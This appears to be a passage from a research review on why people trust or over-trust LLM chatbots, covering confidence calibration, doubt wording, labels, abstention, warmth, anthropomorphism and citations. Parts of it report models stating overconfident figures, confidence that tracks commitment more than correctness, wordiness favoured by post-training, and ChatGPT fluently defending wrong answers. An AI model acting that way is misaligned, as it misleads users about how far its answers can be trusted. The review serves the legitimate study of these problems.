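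Matched wording helped participants tell the LLM's right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't improve their decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the LLM's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked it up or asked someone, so a warning might help more there.

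### The choice of questions

The strongest evidence of over-confidence in this study depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They wanted to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the chosen questions but 63% of the full set. The figures were 63% and 85% for GPT-4o mini, and 50% and 51% for PaLM 2. Readers could not have known that the selection was unusually difficult.

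For GPT-4o mini, the selection could account for all the over-confidence. The model was right 63% of the time on the selected questions, and average confidence can't differ from overall accuracy by more than the ECE of 17 points, so its readers were at most about 80% confident on average. The same confidence would have been too low for the full set, where the model was right 85% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the selection could account for about 8 points of a gap of up to 26. It could explain almost none of the gap for PaLM 2, whose readers had the largest calibration error. People didn't realise that PaLM 2 was wrong about half the time on this test.

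Newer models answer most questions of this kind correctly, so readers who were just as confident in their answers would overestimate their accuracy less. The experiment therefore can't show how much people over-trust chatbots today.

The choice of questions affects discrimination much less, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Suppose the reader in the earlier example had seen the same wrong answers but three times as many right ones, with the same mix of ratings. Accuracy would rise from 56% to 79% and her ECE would fall from 0.22 to 0.11, but her AUC would still be 0.55.

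AUC can still change if the new questions are of a different kind, because some errors are easier to spot than others. The models' own AUC on the full sets was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM 2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini, so the selection changed their AUC modestly. But the readers' AUC was 0.59, and only a very large increase would make their discrimination good. Poor discrimination matters even when a chatbot is usually right, because users can't tell which answers to check.

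### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The longer text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version.

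Neither fluency nor confident wording explains the effect of length very well. Longer texts take more effort to read, so fluency alone should favour the short version, and the researchers varied the expressed confidence separately. Readers may instead take length as a sign of knowledge or effort. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of length.

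Evidence from conversations is less clear. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on tailored and friendly chatbots with about 400 participants, measured the length and readability of each chatbot's answers. Neither predicted how much the chatbot persuaded people. But the experiment didn't vary either one independently, and both changed along with the features it did vary, so the result can't rule out an effect of length, though it doesn't support a large one.

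If people do trust longer answers more, chatbots' wordiness may increase trust in them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research showing that models often use more words than necessary even when told to be concise. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute to this, because people who compare answers tend to prefer detailed ones.

They also suggest that after a model produces an answer, it produces further text that makes the answer seem likely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar result from asking six openly available models how likely an answer was to be right. On average, the models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how the researchers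 asked.

### How well current models state their confidence

To judge how far to trust an answer, a user can ask the chatbot how sure it is. The chatbot generates a confidence figure as text, like the rest of its output, and the figure may differ from the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. Several studies from 2026 compare the stated figure with accuracy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in people. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence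 was 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80% and the true chance was 92%. A chatbot's stated confidence is therefore most misleading on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

Models that reason at length before answering did better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. However, difficulty is easy to judge in this task, since a one-year margin is clearly harder than a 20-year one. It is less easy to judge for a question about a rare drug.

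Models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released at around the same time, had an ECE of 0.34. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.05, but one person is too small a sample to represent people in general.

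*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on answering questions from supplied material. In the simpler version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. A user could correct for this by expecting about five in six answers to be right, but the confidence figures would hardly help her tell which ones were wrong.

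On the same version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was about 92% confident on average and right 89% of the time. It was right in 95% of cases when it stated at least 90% confidence, and in 65% when it stated between 80% and 89%. Lower confidence was therefore some warning that an answer might be wrong, though only 26 answers had less than 90% confidence and only 13 answers in total were wrong. Both models were available to the public in 2026, so how much a user can learn from a chatbot's stated confidence depends heavily on the chatbot.

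A model's confidence can partly predict its success even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it judged it had at least an even chance of solving, and predict its chance of success on each. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as the internal confidence of the much older models that Steyvers and colleagues tested on exam questions.

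A chatbot's stated confidence may also reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, and later let them either give the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. In the four models that didn't reason at length, the ratings had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for confidence based on internal probabilities. A high rating from such a model is better evidence that it will stick to its answer than that the answer is right. People who apply the confidence heuristic to human speakers assume that a speaker who is committed to an answer is also more likely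 to be right.

### When a chatbot expresses doubt

Since readers respond to expressions of doubt, developers could make chatbots express doubt more often. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half the answers expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half expressed it impersonally, with phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Participants could also use any other source.

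People who saw first-person doubt were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no doubt. An unplanned analysis suggested that they also accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The answers contained the same facts, so the difference suggests that readers care whether the *speaker* is unsure, as the confidence heuristic would predict.

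Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt at random, so readers couldn't use them to decide which answers to reject. The doubt may still have helped because the system was wrong half the time, which made extra caution worthwhile. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and expresses doubt at random, the same caution would mostly lead people to question correct answers. Doubt is more useful when it matches the model's internal confidence, as in the matched explanations that Steyvers and colleagues studied.

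### Confidence labels

A developer can put a mark beside an answer instead of changing its wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such marks, which they call factuality indicators, on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and some screenshots included an indicator showing either sources or the chatbot's confidence. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day, five times the correct dose.

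People who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and answers marked with low confidence 3.62. Their average ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned the marks without regard to correctness, so the marks changed people's ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. Even answers with a low-confidence mark, which read "30%" in one version, averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

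Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the kind of indicator no longer detectably affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect, of 1.9 standard deviations. People in this experiment cared a lot about accuracy but could hardly detect it from the answer alone. They saw only one example each, so they couldn't learn whether a chatbot's labels were reliable. Someone who used the same labels for months might take more or less notice of them.

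Part of the problem may be that people interpret confidence labels differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. The labels are meant to guide users' checking, but one user thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

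In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers.

More detailed uncertainty marking doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on the whole answer, on the relations it describes, and on individual word-sized pieces of text. The word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of looking for independent evidence. Only the marks on relations and on whole answers made people less confident in their own final answers.

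### When an AI declines to answer

A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. This would prevent some errors, but users may then assume that the chatbot is sure whenever it does answer.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI withholds advice. Each of the 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. For each decision, they chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their choice. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group was told that its AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions in the middle of the task the AI showed "No advice available". Participants in both groups never learned whether their choices were right.

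The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice. The quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest switched in 38.2% of decisions with the AI that always advised and 53.3% with the AI that sometimes abstained. Everyone else switched in 73.4% of decisions with constant advice and 68.1% with abstention, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference in abstention's effect between the most confident quarter and everyone else was statistically significant.

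Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from following the advice less over time. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers attribute this partly to reduced mental effort, since these participants found the task less demanding. But in their analysis, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the overall 15-point difference.

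The study also tested whether abstention made the AI's remaining advice seem more credible. It found no evidence that abstention raised self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations more than other people's. This counts somewhat against the idea that users read an answer from a selective system as a sign that the system has high confidence in it.

The AI abstained at random and gave only sound advice, so accepting more of that advice did no harm in this experiment and sometimes helped. A real chatbot that abstained on the wrong questions could gain the same acceptance from confident users while still giving them wrong answers.

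## Conversational style and the impression of a mind

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and used simple rules to turn a user's words into a reply. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA would reply "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers now use "the ELIZA effect" to mean reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

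### Social habits and beliefs about minds

In a 2000 review, the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one experiment they described, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its teaching. They gave higher ratings when they entered them on the same computer than on a different one, much as people are kinder about a teacher when speaking to her directly. In another experiment, people watched identical news clips on a television labelled either as a news set or as a set for both news and entertainment. Those who watched on the news set thought the news was better.

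Nass and Moon used "anthropomorphism" to mean a sincere belief that a machine is like a person, and they denied that their participants held this belief. The participants were adults used to computers, who said that being polite to one would be silly. Researchers now mostly use the word more broadly, to mean attributing human qualities, such as understanding or feeling, to something that isn't human. On either definition, people can treat a chatbot socially without believing that it has a mind. One person may type "thank you" to a chatbot from habit, and another because he thinks it tried hard to help him.

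The way people talk about chatbots doesn't settle whether they literally believe chatbots have minds. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which people regularly described artificial agents as having beliefs and goals while accepting that the agents had none. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that a significant number of users may mean such descriptions literally, given how attached some have become to chatbots.

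People who attribute a mind to a machine can attribute some mental capacities and not others. Psychologists distinguish intelligence, such as remembering, reasoning and planning, from experience, such as feeling pleasure, fear or guilt. The two could affect trust differently. A man who thinks a chatbot is intelligent has a reason to believe it knows the right dose of ibuprofen. If he thinks it has feelings, he might believe it cares whether he gets hurt, which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence than to what they call ability.

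### A conversational assistant with false health advice

*Chat but Verify*, a 2026 paper by Liao and Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false information. The researchers told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one of several sample prompts and received an answer containing a false claim, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The answer was written in either a more conversational style or a less conversational one. Participants then rated how credible they found the assistant.

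The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of four verification conditions (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). In the first, participants had no way to verify the answer. In the second, they saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. In the third, they had to click a verification button before continuing, and in the fourth, they could click one if they wished. The two styles and four verification conditions made eight groups of about 60 people each.

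People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar explain this through the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. In their account, this assumption normally lowers people's trust in a machine's advice. A conversational reply seems tailored to the person who asked, which people don't expect from a mechanical device, so the assumption comes to mind less. Trust then rises, even if people don't conclude that the assistant is an expert or that it is accurate.

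The experiment provides stronger evidence that conversational style affected trust than that the machine heuristic explains the effect. Because the researchers assigned the styles at random, they can attribute the difference in trust to style. But they only measured the machine heuristic, so people may instead have found the answer convincing and then concluded that the assistant was less mechanical. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar on the same experiment gave a different explanation, the social presence heuristic, in which people trust a source more because they feel they are with someone. Both heuristics could contribute, but they would call for different remedies. Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine might restore the negative heuristic without doing much to reduce the feeling of being with someone.

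Participants trusted a false answer more when its style was conversational, but trust can rise and still be low, so this doesn't show that most of them believed the claim about ginger. They also sent only one prompt, chosen from a list, so the experiment tested the effect of a conversational style more than the effect of a back-and-forth conversation.

### Who chose to verify

The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of those free to click it did. People who verified were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

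Some of the difference between people who clicked and people who didn't may have existed before anyone clicked. Suppose half the people who see an optional button doubt the answer and rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, while the other half believe it and rate it at 5. If only the doubters click, and clicking has no effect, those who clicked will still rate the answer two points lower. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, most participants either opened non-AI pages on every question or never did, which makes this kind of self-selection plausible.

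One of two ways around the problem is to compare everyone who was offered the optional button, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no button. Chance decided who was in each group, so the groups should contain similar numbers of doubters. If half the people offered the button click it, and their group's average rating is 0.3 points lower than the other group's, then clicking lowered the ratings of those who clicked by an average of 0.6 points, as long as the button had no effect on people who ignored it.

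The other way to test for self-selection is to look at the group who had to click. Both doubters and believers in that group saw the result of the check, so self-selection can't explain a lower average rating than in the group without a button. If required clicks reduced credibility about as much as voluntary ones, self-selection explains little of the result. If voluntary clicks appeared to reduce it much more, self-selection probably explains a good deal, though people may also pay more attention to a check they chose to make.

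Verification was likely to have some effect, because finding that a claim lacks evidence is a good reason to stop believing it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any increase in scepticism counted as an improvement. A useful verification tool must also preserve people's trust in correct answers, which this experiment could not test.

### Warm wording and the same facts

Yazan and colleagues also tested conversational style, using questions that the chatbot sometimes answered correctly. They randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. They had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers to keep the facts the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

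When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The warm answers contained no additional evidence, so something about the style must have made the difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth made people less certain of their own view. Participants may also have given a friendly chatbot the benefit of the doubt or found it harder to contradict. The experiment compared a fairly warm style with a warmer one, since even the neutral chatbot averaged 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

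This doesn't show that the warm chatbot seemed more like an expert. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. They also cite one in which warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but didn't make people more accepting of it. People may follow a friendly chatbot because it puts them at ease, without changing their opinion of how much it knows.

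### Attributed minds and taking advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) compared people's beliefs about an LLM's mind with their responses to its supposed advice. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 US adults 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After every answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

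Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental states. They gave it an average of 59 for states related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, but only 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and guilt. For consciousness, 43% chose the lowest rating. The other 57% allowed for some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, but the median rating was only 6.

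When ChatGPT's supposed choice differed from their own, participants switched to it 58% of the time. Those who thought it more intelligent switched more often. Among people who attributed almost no subjective experience to it, the switching rate was about 3 percentage points higher for each extra 10 points they gave it for intelligence. People who attributed more experience to it tended to switch slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, which would be a drawback in an adviser on population figures. They also think feelings might count in an adviser's favour on relationships or mental health, but they didn't test this.

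People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (*r* = 0.25), but there was strong evidence that they did not accept its advice more often (*r* = −0.10). A survey that measured only trust would have suggested that people who believe a chatbot is conscious are the most likely to follow its advice.

These correlations don't show whether seeing ChatGPT as intelligent made people follow its advice. Someone who had gotten good results from it before might both think it intelligent and take its advice. The results are also weak evidence about over-trust. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants' first answers 62.7% of the time, so switching was about as likely to correct a mistake as to create one, and overall accuracy barely changed.

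### Presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions

To test whether people's beliefs about a chatbot's mind affect their trust in it, researchers have to change those beliefs. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) did this with videos of under five minutes in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. One group watched a video that presented LLMs as machines and explained how they predict the next word. A second group's video presented them as tools for tasks such as summarising text, and a third group's presented them as companions that might connect with people. A fourth group watched no video. None of the 470 US adults in the first experiment had specialist knowledge of AI.

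The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to LLMs. On a seven-point scale, those who watched it rated LLMs an average of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 for everyone else. They also rated LLMs as more human-like, but didn't trust their output more. Trust averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between.

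Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to a new group and measured how much they relied on an LLM. The 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.8% after no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

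The machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Those who had watched the video agreed 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. Knowing how an LLM produces text may have made them more likely to see a contradiction as a sign of error. They were no more sceptical of consistent answers, which readers have less reason to question.

As in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs relied on Theta more, while there was no evidence that attributing emotional capacities mattered. The companion video raised cognitive ratings but had no detectable effect on reliance. These findings are compatible because the expected effect is small. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each extra point for cognitive capacities was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. If that relationship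 is causal, a video that raises the rating by half a point should increase agreement from 75.8% to about 77.3%, which the experiment couldn't have detected reliably with about 150 people in each group. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the companion video on reliance but not a small one.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) changed the chatbot itself, whereas a video changes what people expect of LLMs in general. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence with 58 participants, and of cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) with another 57. Each person had 18 interactions with the chatbot about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships,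 covering every combination of levels twice, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how far ratings rose between the minimal and maximal level of each quality.

| Quality varied | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant |

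Competence made people trust the chatbot more without making it seem more human, while affective empathy made it seem more human without increasing trust. If seeming human were the main source of trust, affective empathy should have raised trust, and competence should have had a much smaller effect.

Warmth raised both, although its effect on trust was only about a quarter as large as that of competence. Nearly all of the increase came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth. The minimally warm chatbot may have come across as cold, in which case the experiment is better evidence that coldness lowers trust than that friendliness raises it. Commercial chatbots are already friendly, so making them friendlier might add little.

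Participants may also have been right to trust the more competent chatbot, since one instructed to be incoherent and incapable probably gives worse answers. They were mostly students in their early twenties who knew they were talking to an AI, and they reported how much they trusted it rather than acting on its advice.

### Does anthropomorphism cause over-trust?

Many researchers warn that a human-like chatbot leads people to trust it too much. This is true only if human-like features increase trust, do so by giving an impression of a mind, and produce more trust than the answers deserve. The false-answer experiments come closest to showing the first and last of these. Liao and Sundar found more trust in false health claims, and Yazan and colleagues found more agreement with wrong answers. Neither experiment establishes that an impression of a mind was responsible, since style can also have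 these effects through politeness, comfort or the sense that a reply is tailored.

Other studies find no effect of human-likeness. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people in the Netherlands a video of an emergency worker getting information from a chatbot. Trust averaged 4.84 out of 7 when the chatbot used human-like language and 4.81 when it used machine-like language. People who thought the chatbot more intelligent or more lively trusted it more. However, the study isn't a strong test of whether human-likeness affects trust, because the language hardly changed how human the chatbot seemed (an average of 3.09 out of 5 for the human-like version and 2.87 for the machine-like one). Participants also watched someone else's conversation instead of talking to the chatbot themselves.

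In Bouyzourn and Birch's student survey, perceived expertise was a significant predictor of trust in ChatGPT, but human-likeness wasn't. All the students rated the same product, so the survey can't show how their trust would change if ChatGPT became more or less human-like. One of the four students they interviewed, a linguist, at first appreciated ChatGPT's fluency but trusted it less after noticing that it used the same sentence structures "over and over".

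Lack and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". To hand over a difficult judgement, people need to see the other party as able to judge, and a chatbot can give that impression by seeming to have a mind, including when it displays its reasoning. But the impression doesn't give them a reason to defer. Lack and colleagues point out that everyone agrees other people have minds, yet most people would ask only someone they believe to be competent to calculate a dose or interpret a contract. On this view, people would have no reason to defer to a chatbot that seemed to have a mind but no special knowledge.

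The argument fits the finding that people who attribute intelligence to a chatbot tend to take its advice, with no such link for attributing feelings, but it fits less well with the effects of warmth. The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment gave the same facts as the neutral one, so if only perceived competence drives deference, warmth must have made the chatbot seem more competent. Nobody has shown that it did. Lack and colleagues haven't tested their account. A direct test would vary how human-like and how competent a chatbot seems, and check whether competence increases reliance more when the chatbot also seems to have a mind. Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence in a similar way and found no such interaction, though they measured trust rather than reliance.

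Part of the disagreement is over what "anthropomorphism" means. In the broad sense, it includes crediting a chatbot with human qualities such as understanding and reasoning. These beliefs do predict reliance, though the evidence is mostly correlational. If the term means attributing feelings or a human personality, the evidence that it makes people follow factual advice is weak. A company that removed its chatbot's emojis and expressions of sympathy might therefore do little to change the more important belief that the chatbot understands the subject.

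Even when an LLM makes a better impression than a person, people don't necessarily act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an LLM, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They judged the LLM more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. The LLM had shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often, which could explain the higher ratings even if participants had no impression of a mind. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Human advice didn't change them either, so this doesn't show that people discounted the LLM's advice because it came from an AI.

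## Explanations, citations and displayed reasoning

Like the LLM in the donation experiment, chatbots usually give reasons for their recommendations without being asked. A chatbot that tells a man with high blood pressure to avoid ibuprofen will probably add that the drug can make the body retain salt and water, and it may link to a hospital's website.

### Why reasons and references persuade

A reason or reference can make a speaker more believable even to a listener who never checks it. Someone who can explain a claim probably has grounds for it, because people who are guessing often can't think of a good reason. The speaker also risks being proved wrong, since a listener could ask an expert about the reason or look up the reference.

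*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the philosopher Annette Baier, who linked trust to a willingness not to monitor someone. A customer who trusts her mechanic doesn't stand over him while he works. Ding and colleagues predicted that people would trust an answer more if they *could* check it, but that those who did check would trust it less. They also expected citations to work as social proof, because a citation suggests that someone else endorses the answer.

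A chatbot's reasons are a weaker signal, because an LLM can produce them for almost any answer. While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph defending each answer, and only three of the 12 paragraphs defending incorrect answers contradicted themselves.

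Some explanations contain no information, such as "Take 400 milligrams, because that is the right amount to take." *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such placebo explanations affected people's trust in a system. According to psychological work that Kim and colleagues review, superficial features of an explanation have more influence on people who have little time or knowledge.

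### Explaining an answer and explaining a model

A chatbot may explain why its advice is right, as in "Ibuprofen makes the body retain salt," or describe how it arrived at the advice, as in "I compared three medical guidelines." A reader can check the statement about salt in a textbook, and it supports the advice regardless of what happened inside the model. The statement about guidelines is a claim about the model's own processing, which a reader can't check from the text.

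People often mistake a chatbot's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people about ChatGPT's explanations, and nine thought the explanations described its process more or less accurately. Some got this impression from step-by-step layouts, others from citations. The nine included people with technical knowledge of LLMs. Others who knew the technology well rejected the idea, and one described ChatGPT as "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

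Citations are ambiguous in the same way, because a link may lead to a page the chatbot used or to one that software found afterwards. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, an LLM answered first and a program then searched Google for pages related to the answer. Those pages might support the answer, but they weren't its source.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

In June 2024, Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people, who each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. The participants ended up agreeing with its first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was 6.15 out of 7, about the same as in the right answers they accepted (5.97).

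They then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Only three of 47 answers changed, but confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by checking sources. Across both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

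For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 308 US adults to answer eight two-choice questions with help from Theta, the fictional LLM also used in the experiment with videos about companions and machines. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table's last column averages the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

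| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be more plausible.

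Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points, with no significant difference between the two increases. When Theta gave explanations, participants rated how well it justified right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations seemed to satisfy people whether the answer was right or wrong. About two-thirds of those who saw no explanation wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw one.

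Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, sources reduced agreement by only about six points.

Three of the wrong answers came with an explanation that contradicted them. One was that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation and 73.2% for wrong answers without one. The contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation, but people still usually accepted the answers. Because the contradictions arose by accident on only three questions, something else about those questions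 may explain part of the difference.

### Real and random citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one, or five. Some of those who saw citations got real search results, and others got web addresses taken at random from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

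The figures in the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* give only weak support to Ding and colleagues' conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random reduced it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. The paper doesn't test whether that gain differs from zero.

The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If each person's ratings correlated at 0.3, the true standard errors would be almost twice the reported ones. The effect of citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not. The experiment therefore shows that citations raise trust slightly, but leaves it unclear how much their relevance matters.

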